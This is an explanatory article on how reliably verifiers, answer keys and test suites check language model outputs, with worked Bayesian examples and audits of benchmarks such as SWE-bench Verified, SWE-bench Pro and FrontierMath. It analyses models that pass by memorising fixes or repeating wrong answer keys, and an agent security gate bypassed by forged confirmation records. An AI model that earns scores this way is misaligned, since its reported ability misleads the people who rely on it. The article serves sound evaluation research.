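# Anchor reliability in verifying language model outputs

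## What a verification rests on

Language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who build on these models often check an answer before passing it on. The generator is the model whose answer is being checked. The verifier is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the answer. The anchor is what the verifier treats as true during the check, such as an answer key, a test suite, a retrieved document or another model's opinion. Anchor reliability concerns how far the anchor deserves to be treated as true, and how strongly an acceptance supports the answer when the anchor is unreliable.

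Suppose a user asks a model for 59 × 56, and the model drops a carry and answers 3,204 instead of 3,304. The user could check the answer with a calculator, an answer key or a second model.

When the anchor is a calculator, its arithmetic is reliable for numbers of this size. The weak point is the choice of what to type. If the original problem concerned 59 crates of 65 eggs and the model misread it as 59 crates of 56, a calculator given the model's own expression will confirm a correct product that answers the wrong question. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) distinguishes a reference that certifies the answer from a recomputation that certifies only the computation. His own checker, built on the computer algebra library SymPy, passed all 42 of its unit cases, but in use the language model sometimes gave it the wrong sub-problem. On a set of 20 problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and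 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. The set is small, but it is enough to show that verification can be unreliable even when the checker itself works correctly.

When the anchor is an answer key, it is a line that somebody wrote earlier, and it may contain a misprint. The comparison can also fail when the key is right, because equal answers can take different forms, such as √8 and 2√2. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer-matching programs for mathematics, tested them on rewritten answers that were certified as equivalent. One program rejected 35.1% of the variants involving square roots, and another rejected 0.2%.

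The second model's only anchor is its own answer to 59 × 56, because it has no answer key or calculator. If it drops the same carry, it will mark 3,204 as correct.

### How much an acceptance is worth

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. A user with an accepted answer wants to know the chance that it is correct instead. This is the precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

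Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers under two versions of the check, which differ only in how many of this generator's wrong answers the verifier accepts.

| | False acceptance rate 20% | False acceptance rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 400 | 80 | 320 |
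| Precision of acceptance | 570 / 650 = 0.877 | 570 / 890 = 0.640 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 |

In the left column, the check raises the probability that an accepted answer is right from 0.60 to 0.877. In the right column, it raises that probability by only four percentage points. Testing the verifier only on correct answers would not reveal this difference, because it accepts 95% of them in both cases.

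The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write p for the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t for the acceptance rate on correct answers and f for the false acceptance rate. Then

precision of acceptance = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works in this form:

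odds after acceptance = odds before × t / f

The likelihood ratio, t / f, measures how much evidence an acceptance provides. A generator that is right 60% of the time starts at odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 4.75 gives odds of 7.125, or a probability of 0.877, while multiplying by 1.19 gives odds of 1.78, or a probability of 0.640. A verifier that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance does not change the odds.

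The likelihood ratio has a long history in medicine. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes it as the Bayesian factor for interpreting a diagnostic test. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* treats a ratio above 10 as a large increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 as moderate, 2 to 5 as small and 1 to 2 as minimal. On this rough scale, even the better verifier in the table, which passes 95% of correct answers and catches 80% of wrong ones, provides only a small amount of evidence each time it accepts an answer.

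Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a further quantity, verifier gain, which is the precision of acceptance minus the generator's accuracy. It is the most a system can expect to gain in accuracy by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Verifier gain is 0.277 for the first column and 0.040 for the second.

The poor verifier still has some use. Of the 110 answers it rejects, 80 are wrong, so a rejection lowers the chance that an answer is right from 0.60 to 0.27. A team could sensibly act on its rejections while giving its approvals almost no weight.

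Measured error rates vary a good deal between verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, reports a language model verifier with a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so the verifier's acceptance would raise the probability that our generator's answer is right from 0.60 to 0.79. The same synthesis reports that another model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Its acceptance is stronger evidence, even though it rejects more correct answers, because its likelihood ratio is about 30. If the 2.0% held for our generator, an answer that AceMath-7B-RM accepted would be right with probability 0.98.

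That condition matters because the wrong responses in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, which a verifier may catch easily while passing the mistakes that a particular generator tends to make. A false acceptance rate therefore means little unless one knows where the wrong answers came from, and Han argues that one must measure it on the generator's own errors. The 80% in the table is plausible. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that vision-language models checking their own answers to medical image questions accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

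Precision also depends on how often the generator is right. With the better verifier from the table, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.98 if the generator is right 90% of the time, but only 0.35 if it is right 10% of the time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has this problem in its comparison of a smaller and a larger verifier, each judging the outputs of the model trained with it. The smaller verifier had lower precision, but the two trained models also differed, so the gap could come from the verifiers or the models. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't include the starting odds that an answer is correct, but it still depends on which errors the generator makes.

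### When a second verdict adds nothing

We can add a second check to a weak one, but whether this helps depends on conditional independence. Two verifiers are conditionally independent if, once we know whether an answer is correct, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's.

Conditional independence is a weaker claim than saying that two verifiers' verdicts are unrelated. Two decent verifiers will agree often because both respond to the truth. In the left column of the table, a verifier accepts 65% of all answers, and a second verifier of the same quality, conditionally independent of the first, accepts 86% of those that the first accepted. That agreement is harmless because it arises from most of the accepted answers being right. Agreement becomes a problem when, among the wrong answers alone, verifiers agree more often than their separate error rates would predict.

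If the two verifiers are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two acceptances at 4.75 each give a factor of about 22.6, which raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1.5 to about 34, a probability of 0.97. The first verifier accepts 80 of the 400 wrong answers, and the second rejects 64 of those 80.

If the second verifier copies the first, it accepts the same 80 wrong answers and 570 correct ones. Its acceptance rate among answers the first accepted is 100% whether they are correct or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that an accepted answer is correct stays at 0.877. The two approvals give the user no more evidence than one. *Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026) formalizes this by dividing an observation's weight among its copies, so that sixteen copies of one fact count as one fact.

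Most real verifiers fall between these cases. If they learned from overlapping text or are given similar prompts, they miss some of the same errors without being copies. Choosing the second verifier from another model family may reduce these shared errors, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that verifiers from different families are not necessarily conditionally independent. One has to measure how often they make the same errors, using answers whose correctness is known by other means.

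### Random and systematic error

Behind the arithmetic of copies lies an older distinction from the theory of measurement. Random error changes from one reading to the next, and systematic error stays the same. If every reading is the truth plus a fixed bias b plus noise of variance σ², then the average of n independent readings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ² / n

Taking more readings shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the average converges on the true value plus b.

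A language model's error rate doesn't show whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. Model A has a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently at each attempt. Model B is always right on 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Nobody could tell them apart from a single pass. If each question is asked many times and the majority answer is taken, Model A's probability of being right rises to about 0.85 with 25 attempts and about 0.98 with 101, while Model B stays at 60%. Model B is also perfectly consistent on the questions it gets wrong, which an observer could easily mistake for justified confidence.

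Verifiers differ in the same way. A false acceptance rate of 20% may mean that the verifier has a one-in-five chance of accepting any wrong answer on each attempt, in which case asking again helps. It may instead mean that one in five wrong answers contains a kind of error that the verifier accepts nearly every time.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what one repeats. A model that misreads a particular phrase will misread it in all 101 attempts at the same prompt, but rewording the prompt may remove the mistake. If the model holds a false belief about the subject, rewording will probably not help, though a reference book might. Repetition averages out only the errors that vary between attempts. Song similarly points out that sampling can expose independent errors, but not an error that keeps every answer consistent with the others. Detecting that kind of error requires an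 anchor from outside the set of answers.

### Three faults of an anchor

An anchor can verify a model's outputs only if its errors do not correlate with the model's. According to Song, this assumption fails when the anchor is biased, adversarial, or drawn from the same model as the answers. His experiments avoid these problems by using exact arithmetic and the outputs of reference programs as anchors, which he calls unusually strong.

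A biased anchor is wrong in a fixed way that nobody intended. Suppose the answer key lists 3,204 for 59 × 56, when the correct product is 3,304. Every correct answer then fails, and only 3,204 passes. If the generator's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, it will rarely produce 3,204, so the misprint mostly causes false rejections. It causes a false acceptance when the generator makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, and both could easily drop a carry. Checking the key again doesn't reveal the error, because it always lists the same number. In Song's example, an anchor of 43 with a large weight pulls a set of correct 42s to the wrong value.

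An anchor can also be biased by what it leaves out. In one of Yin's problems, the correct answer was both 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the condition correctly confirmed that value but could not reveal that 0 was missing. Test suites for programs have the same weakness, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

An attacker chooses where a hostile anchor is wrong, so its average accuracy is not very informative. If an attacker alters only the line they need in a key of 1,000 lines, the key is still 99.9% accurate. Yin describes a security gate that lets a software agent act only when a record shows that the user confirmed the action. With honest records, the gate stopped every unauthorised action in the test. When attackers could forge records at a rate of 10%, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The gate used the same logic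 in both conditions, and only its anchor, the records, had changed. A random audit is also a weaker defence against a hostile anchor than against a biased one, because an attacker who can guess which lines the auditor will read can leave those alone.

The remaining fault is an anchor that the generator produced, directly or indirectly, by writing the key or the tests or by stating the condition that the verifier then enforces. This fault is easy to overlook because such an anchor can be as accurate as any other. Suppose a generator and two answer keys are each right on 60% of 1,000 questions. The first key comes from an unrelated source, and it accepts 60% of the generator's correct answers. It accepts a wrong answer only if it happens to contain the same wrong value, which we assume is true for 4% of the wrong answers. It therefore accepts 360 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, so the precision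 of acceptance is 360 / 376, or 0.96. The second key is the generator's own stored answers, so it accepts everything and precision stays at 0.60. The difference in precision comes entirely from how much each key's errors overlap with the generator's.

Yin treats an answer from any other language model as external to the generator but not independent of it, and ranks it with a model's unsupported claim about itself. That seems too strict as a general rule. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resemble the generator's, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees and that a sufficiently different model can supply some evidence. Until someone measures how much, a second model's approval of 3,204 could have a likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 upwards.

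## How a wrong reference yields a stable wrong answer

A user who doubts a model's answer to 59 × 56 can ask it related questions, such as the same question reworded, twice the product, and the product minus 23. The correct answers, starting with the original question, are 3,304, 3,304, 6,608 and 3,281. If the model's answers aren't related to each other as the questions require, at least one is wrong. Song uses this item and others like it to test a theory that treats the answers to related questions as a system of equations. The theory gives the conditions under which the equations determine which answers are wrong, and shows what happens when one of the equations contains a false number.

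### Relations, anchors and the margin

The first step is to put the answers on a common scale. Halving the third answer and adding 23 to the fourth should make all four equal. Write z for the list of converted answers. The relation operator D is a matrix that turns z into a list of gaps, one for each relation. With three answers, and relations linking the first to the second and the second to the third,

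Dz = (z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂)

Every gap is zero when the answers are consistent. The anchor operator A picks out whatever an outside source can check, and b is the value that source gives. If a calculator supplies the first answer, then Az is z₁ and b is the number it shows. An anchor can also cover only part of an answer, such as when a test suite fixes a program's output on eight inputs.

The corruption budget k is the largest number of the model's answers that the analyst assumes could be wrong. The actual number of wrong answers may exceed k.

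Now suppose two people disagree about the true answers, and let h be the difference between their two lists. The relations and anchors can settle the dispute only if h leaves some trace in them. The margin measures the faintest such trace:

γ_k(D, A) = minimum of √(‖Dh‖² + ‖Ah‖²) / ‖h‖

The minimum runs over every nonzero h that changes at most 2k answers. The double bars denote ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The numerator is the amount by which h disturbs the relations and anchors, and the denominator is the size of h. If the margin is zero, some nonzero h leaves the relations and anchors undisturbed, so the two people could disagree with no way to settle who is right.

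### Agreement without truth

In Song's simplest example, the model answers 19 to three paraphrases of a question whose true answer is 17. Both gaps are 19 − 19 = 0, as they would be if it had answered 17 each time. The lists of wrong and correct answers differ by h = (2, 2, 2), and Dh = (0, 0).

Relations alone cannot detect a shared error. D is linear, so if a shared error h satisfies Dh = 0, then D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz, and the gaps between the answers don't change. A method that works from the gaps therefore receives the same input and returns the same output whether the answers are all 17 or all 19, so it is wrong in at least one case. Randomising the method doesn't help, because in at least one case its expected error is still at least half the length of h, or about 1.7 here. Looking at the answers themselves, as majority voting does, doesn't help either. Voting on 19, 19, 19 returns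 19, but a model would also give those three answers if 19 were correct.

A violated consistency relation between a system's answers is more informative than a satisfied one, because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong. Proving that a system is consistent is hard, and a consistent system can still be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) therefore looks for violations to test systems whose answers nobody can grade.

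The same problem arises when trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations. Contrast-consistent search looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, because knowledge should have this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can have it too. In their experiments, such methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent. The problem also affects factual error detectors. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), the training-free detector that worked best on inconsistent errors performed at or below chance on errors that the model repeated.

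### What a positive margin guarantees

Relations can still locate isolated errors. Suppose four converted answers are 42, 42, 47 and 42, and relations link the first to each of the others. If at most one answer is wrong, it must be the third, because changing any other single answer would still leave two linked answers that disagree. With only two answers, 42 and 47, nobody could tell which was wrong.

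Song's identifiability theorem generalizes this by showing that the margin γ_k is positive exactly when the relations and anchors, read without noise, identify every possible pattern of up to k wrong answers.

Suppose two different error patterns, each affecting at most k answers, produce the same gaps and the same anchor readings. Their difference affects at most 2k answers and has no effect on the gaps or anchor readings, so the margin is zero. Conversely, if the margin is zero, some nonzero error pattern h affects at most 2k answers without changing the gaps or anchor readings. Those answers can be split into two groups of at most k. The part of h on one group and the sign-reversed part on the other are then two error patterns that produce identical observations. No method could tell them apart, which is why the definition uses 2k instead of k.

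The guarantee depends on the budget k, the number of answers that may be wrong. For the three paraphrases with no anchor and k = 1, the margin is about 0.62, because the only undetectable difference changes all three answers and 2k is only two. Every gap is zero, yet the answer is still 19. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only one wrong answer at k = 1, and all three answers here are wrong. At k = 2 the margin falls to zero. Adding an anchor of weight 1 to the first answer raises it to about 0.45, even if all three answers may be wrong. If that anchor correctly gives 17, then 17, 17, 17 is the only list that satisfies both the anchor and the paraphrase relations.

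Anchors also have to be in the right places. In one simulation, Song arranged answers in six separate pairs, allowed for one error, and anchored one pair at a time. The margin stayed at zero through the first five anchors because an error in an unanchored pair could belong to either answer. The sixth anchor raised the margin to 0.524, and exact recovery began.

When the readings are noisy, the margin also limits the size of the mistake. Let ε be an upper limit on the total error in the relations and anchor readings. Take any correction that changes at most k answers and fits the observations to within ε. Its distance from the true correction is at most

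2ε / γ_k

The true correction also fits to within ε, so the traces of the two corrections differ by at most 2ε. By the definition of the margin, a difference of length ‖h‖ leaves a trace of at least γ_k‖h‖, so ‖h‖ is at most 2ε/γ_k. With a margin of 0.5 and noise of 0.02, the mistake is at most 0.08.

No method can remove the dependence on 1/γ_k. One can scale the difference that is hardest to detect until the noise hides it, then split it into two error patterns that fit the same observation. Any estimate then misses at least one of them by at least half the distance between them.

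### Tests with exact anchors

Song tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models, with 128 arithmetic items and 64 short programming tasks. Each item had four versions. For the main test, he built sets of four answers from the models' logs, each with one real wrong answer and three correct ones. He then tried to repair each set under ten arrangements of relations and anchors.

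Every arrangement with a positive margin recovered all the answers exactly. Arrangements with zero margin did so in 22% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the arrangement. The rank correlation between margin and repair accuracy was about 0.45. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the experiments covered two models or four, but its pooled correlations, 0.449 and 0.451, are almost the same.

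This correlation is weaker support for the theory than it may appear. Five of the ten arrangements have a margin of exactly zero, and the other five leave no error in the results listed for the two small models. In those results, the correlation can reflect only the difference between zero and positive margins, so we can't use it to judge whether a margin of 1.4 is better than one of 0.8.

The main test also excludes shared errors, because three of the four answers are always correct. When all four answers are wrong, even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to choose. In the models' unaltered answers, Phi-3-mini got all four versions wrong on 62.5% of the arithmetic items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 77.3%, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B on 7.8%.

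All the anchors in these tests were exact, so this single-author preprint does not test a biased anchor on a real model. Its evidence about biased anchors consists of the algebra and one short worked example.

### A heavier anchor, a worse answer

In that example the truth is 42, all the model's answers are 42, and a heavily weighted anchor gives 43. Song describes the outcome without calculating it, but the arithmetic is simple. Take three answers and require the relations to hold exactly, so that the repaired answers share a single value c. Then choose c to minimise

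w(c − 43)² + 3(c − 42)²

Here w is the anchor's weight, and each answer has a weight of 1. The solution is the weighted average c = (43w + 126) / (w + 3).

| Anchor weight w | Repaired answer c | Error, c − 42 | Change in c if all three answers rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 42.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 42.769 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 42.971 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
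| 1,000 | 42.997 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The error is w / (w + 3) and the change is 3 / (w + 3). They always add up to 1, so any gain in stability is an equal loss of accuracy. At w = 100, shifting the anchor by 1 moves the result by 0.97, while shifting all three answers by 1 moves it by only 0.03. Someone who tested the system only by shifting the answers might reasonably conclude that it was robust.

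Asking the model again corrects c only slowly. At w = 100, it takes 100 answers of 42 to bring c down to 42.5, even if every answer counts as separate evidence.

The margin gives no warning of the problem. For two answers joined by one relation, with an anchor of strength a on one of them, Song derives

γ₁² = (2 + a² − √(a⁴ + 4)) / 2

The square of a corresponds to w. The margin is 0 without an anchor, about 0.62 at a = 1, and 0.995 at a = 10. The anchor's value, b, does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same whether b is 42 or 43. The margin measures how sensitive the repaired answers are to errors in the observations, so a high margin is not evidence that the anchor is true.

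The error bound holds only if ε includes the anchor's bias. An anchor that is off by 1 and has a strength of 10 contributes an error of 10, so the correct bound is at least 2 × 10 / 0.995, or about 20, which is too large to be useful. A user who believes the anchor is nearly exact might set ε to 0.02 and, allowing for both answers being wrong, calculate a bound of 0.04, even though each repaired answer would be off by about 1.

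### When a conflict reveals the fault

Three answers are 42 and the anchor is 43, so the conflict is plain before anyone combines the sources. Combining them by least squares hides most of it. At w = 100, the result differs from the anchor by only 0.03, so checking it against the anchor would show an excellent fit.

The repair procedure in Song's arithmetic tests would handle this case better. It changes at most one answer and returns the rounded median of the corrected values. With the three answers linked in a chain and an anchor of weight 100 on the first, it would move the first answer to 42.99, leave the others at 42 and return 42. A gap of about 1 would remain between the first and second answers, which would show that no single wrong answer explains the data.

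The same procedure would also reject a correct anchor. If the answers are 19, 19, 19 and the anchor correctly gives 17, the procedure moves the first answer to 17.02 and returns 19. Allowing all three answers to change gives 17 in this case, but it also gives 43 in the case with the wrong anchor. In both cases, unanimous answers disagree with one anchor, and the equations don't determine which is right.

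To decide, one needs to know how often each side is wrong. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, and a model that always agrees with itself is wrong on 5%, independently of the key. Leaving aside questions where both are wrong, the key is at fault in a proportion of conflicts equal to

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

For a better model that is wrong on 0.5% of questions, 67% of disagreements with the key come from errors in the key. So as models improve, a disagreement with the same key is more likely to come from an error in the key. A user who marks the model wrong at every disagreement will never discover these errors.

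When the verifier is a language model, the conflict can be harder to see because the designer doesn't control how much weight the model gives the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examined why model judges given swapped reference answers often ignored them. When the swapped reference matched the judge's existing beliefs, the judge was almost as accurate as with the original. The failures therefore seem to come from the judge relying on its own beliefs when the reference contradicts them. This may protect against a false reference when the judge is right, but it may also lead a mistaken judge to reject a true one.

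Using the judge's own answer as the reference causes a similar problem. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this improved judging on questions the judge answered correctly but worsened it on questions the judge got wrong, where it could reject correct answers because they differed from its own.

If the model's answers contain the same error as the anchor, for example if all three are 43, there is no conflict. Finding the error then requires checking the anchor against its source. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logical reasoning benchmark, faced this problem because a solver program produces its answer key from formal encodings of each question. Two independently written encodings can contain the same misreading and therefore give the same wrong answer.

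A checker looks for such errors by comparing each encoding with the original text. It temporarily removes one constraint and examines the situations this newly allows. If the text permits one of those situations, the constraint wrongly excluded it. A human logic expert then reviews the evidence. This process can uncover a mistake in the key even when every available answer matches the key.

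## Benchmarks with faulty tests and answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models, and its anchor is an answer key or a test suite. Because many people rely on the same anchor, one mistake in it can distort the published scores of many models. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard software engineering benchmark for some time, is a well-documented case.

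Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change that code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass on any code that resolves the issue. The others pass both before and after the maintainers' fix, and check that the model's change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

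OpenAI created this set in 2024 by cleaning up an older benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. When an engineer flagged a fault, another team checked it. OpenAI mentions no check by an outside group.

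The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't ask for. In 26, they checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. As a share of all 500 problems, 82 is 16.4%. This is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362. Those problems probably have fewer tests that reject good code, since o3 passed them consistently. But o3 could also have passed because it had seen the fix before, or because the tests were too weak to catch its mistakes.

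One of the faulty problems comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user complains that pyreverse, a pylint tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes, ignores type hints, which are notes stating what type of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but that name does not appear in the user's complaint. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in that file, so the solution fails even if its diagrams are exactly what the user wanted.

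In one problem from SymPy, the maintainers fixed three issues at once and wrote tests for all three, but the model receives a description of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given and then failed the tests for the other two.

### Passing by memory

The name `get_annotation` appears in the maintainers' published fix, so a model that saw this fix in training has a better chance of passing. OpenAI found signs that this was happening when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

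On a set of 500 problems, 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points. That is slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, although OpenAI doesn't say the rise came from these problems.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorization of every problem in the set. GPT-5 had access to the maintainers' fix and had 15 turns to elicit memorized material from the other model. For each strong result, another model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI published a few examples but no overall rate, so we know that all three models had been exposed to some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores.

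Memorization helps a model most when the tests are faulty. A model that has memorized the pylint fix will use the name the tests require and pass, while a model that writes an equally good fix from scratch will probably fail. The difference in their scores then measures what was in their training data.

### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

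An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews are not fully independent, because both covered only the flagged tasks and the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

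The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's outside audit of the whole set, which found a somewhat lower share of faulty tasks, with 15% to 24% unsolvable. Much of the difference may arise because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so weak that incomplete fixes can pass, and these tasks are solvable. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Without these tasks, OpenAI's two figures drop to roughly 23% and 25%.

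The best models had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Either way, we can't treat a high score on this benchmark as a count of correct solutions.

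OpenAI didn't publish a corrected version of either benchmark, so its audits don't show how the ranking of models would change. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Repairing FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a corrected version. Models answer each problem by submitting a short program that returns the solution. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

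The corrected set came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch therefore both maintained and audited the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, but all score higher on the corrected one. It is harder to say how much of a particular model's rise comes from the correction. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which predates the corrected version, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4.

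The correction alone can't explain this difference. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch corrected only 12 problems in this tier. Even if GPT-5.5 had kept all 17 and gained all 12, it would have solved only 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. The rest of the rise must come from something else, such as different test settings or chance.

Results published before the correction give little reason to think that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised FrontierMath answers, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the model's results on the problems OpenAI can access with its results on those Epoch holds back. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-back ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference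 is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions.

### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

In the pylint example, the fix a model might remember is good code. Memorising a wrong answer key is worse because the model then earns points for false answers.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A answers 98% of the questions correctly, whether or not the key is right, and its errors never match the key's. Model B answers 94% of the questions correctly where the key is right and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 50.

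| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right, of 950 | 931 | 893 |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong, of 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Wrong keys repeated, of 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Benchmark score | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| Share of answers that are true | 98.0% | 89.3% |

Model B ranks first by 1.2 points, although Model A is better by 8.7 points. The answer key accepts 50 of Model B's 107 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 47%, and none of Model A's 20.

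These errors are systematic, so rerunning the benchmark produces the same ranking, and averaging over many runs only makes B's lead look more certain.

A model that answered every question correctly would score 95% on this benchmark, so a model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong keys. A score below 95% doesn't show whether a model has matched any wrong keys, so B's 94.3% looks like an ordinary good result.

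A model can learn wrong answer keys without training on the benchmark itself. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that developers build new benchmarks and training data from old benchmarks and copy their errors. Land searched for such errors with a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land applied it to 114 models and seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Some models also agreed with the wrong labels unusually often, Land reports, as Model B does.

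Other models show the opposite pattern. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected the answer key of a benchmark in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. If a model had memorised the old key, its score on the corrected questions should fall. On the 211 questions where the label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5, so it had mostly been giving good answers that the old key marked wrong. The paper treats this as evidence against memorised labels but not as proof.

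### Do the errors affect every model equally?

One might reply that every model faces the same faulty key, so the scores may be too low but the ranking is still right. Whether this holds depends on how often each model repeats the key's errors. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, c a model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the share of wrong keys it repeats. Then

score = (1 − e)·c + e·m

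If two models have the same m, the last term is the same for both, and the model with the higher c scores higher. Suppose Model B had never learned the key and was correct on 94% of all questions, without matching any wrong key. It would score 89.3% against A's 93.1%. The ranking would be right, and the gap of 3.8 points would be close to the true gap of 4.

The ranking reverses when B gains more from repeating the key's errors than A gains on the correctly keyed questions. A's advantage on those questions is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8 points, and the wrong keys are worth 5 points in total, so B has to repeat more than 76% of them to overtake A. If B's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions were 97% instead of 94%, it would only have to repeat more than 19%. The reply is therefore least reliable for closely matched models, which are often the ones a user wants to choose between.

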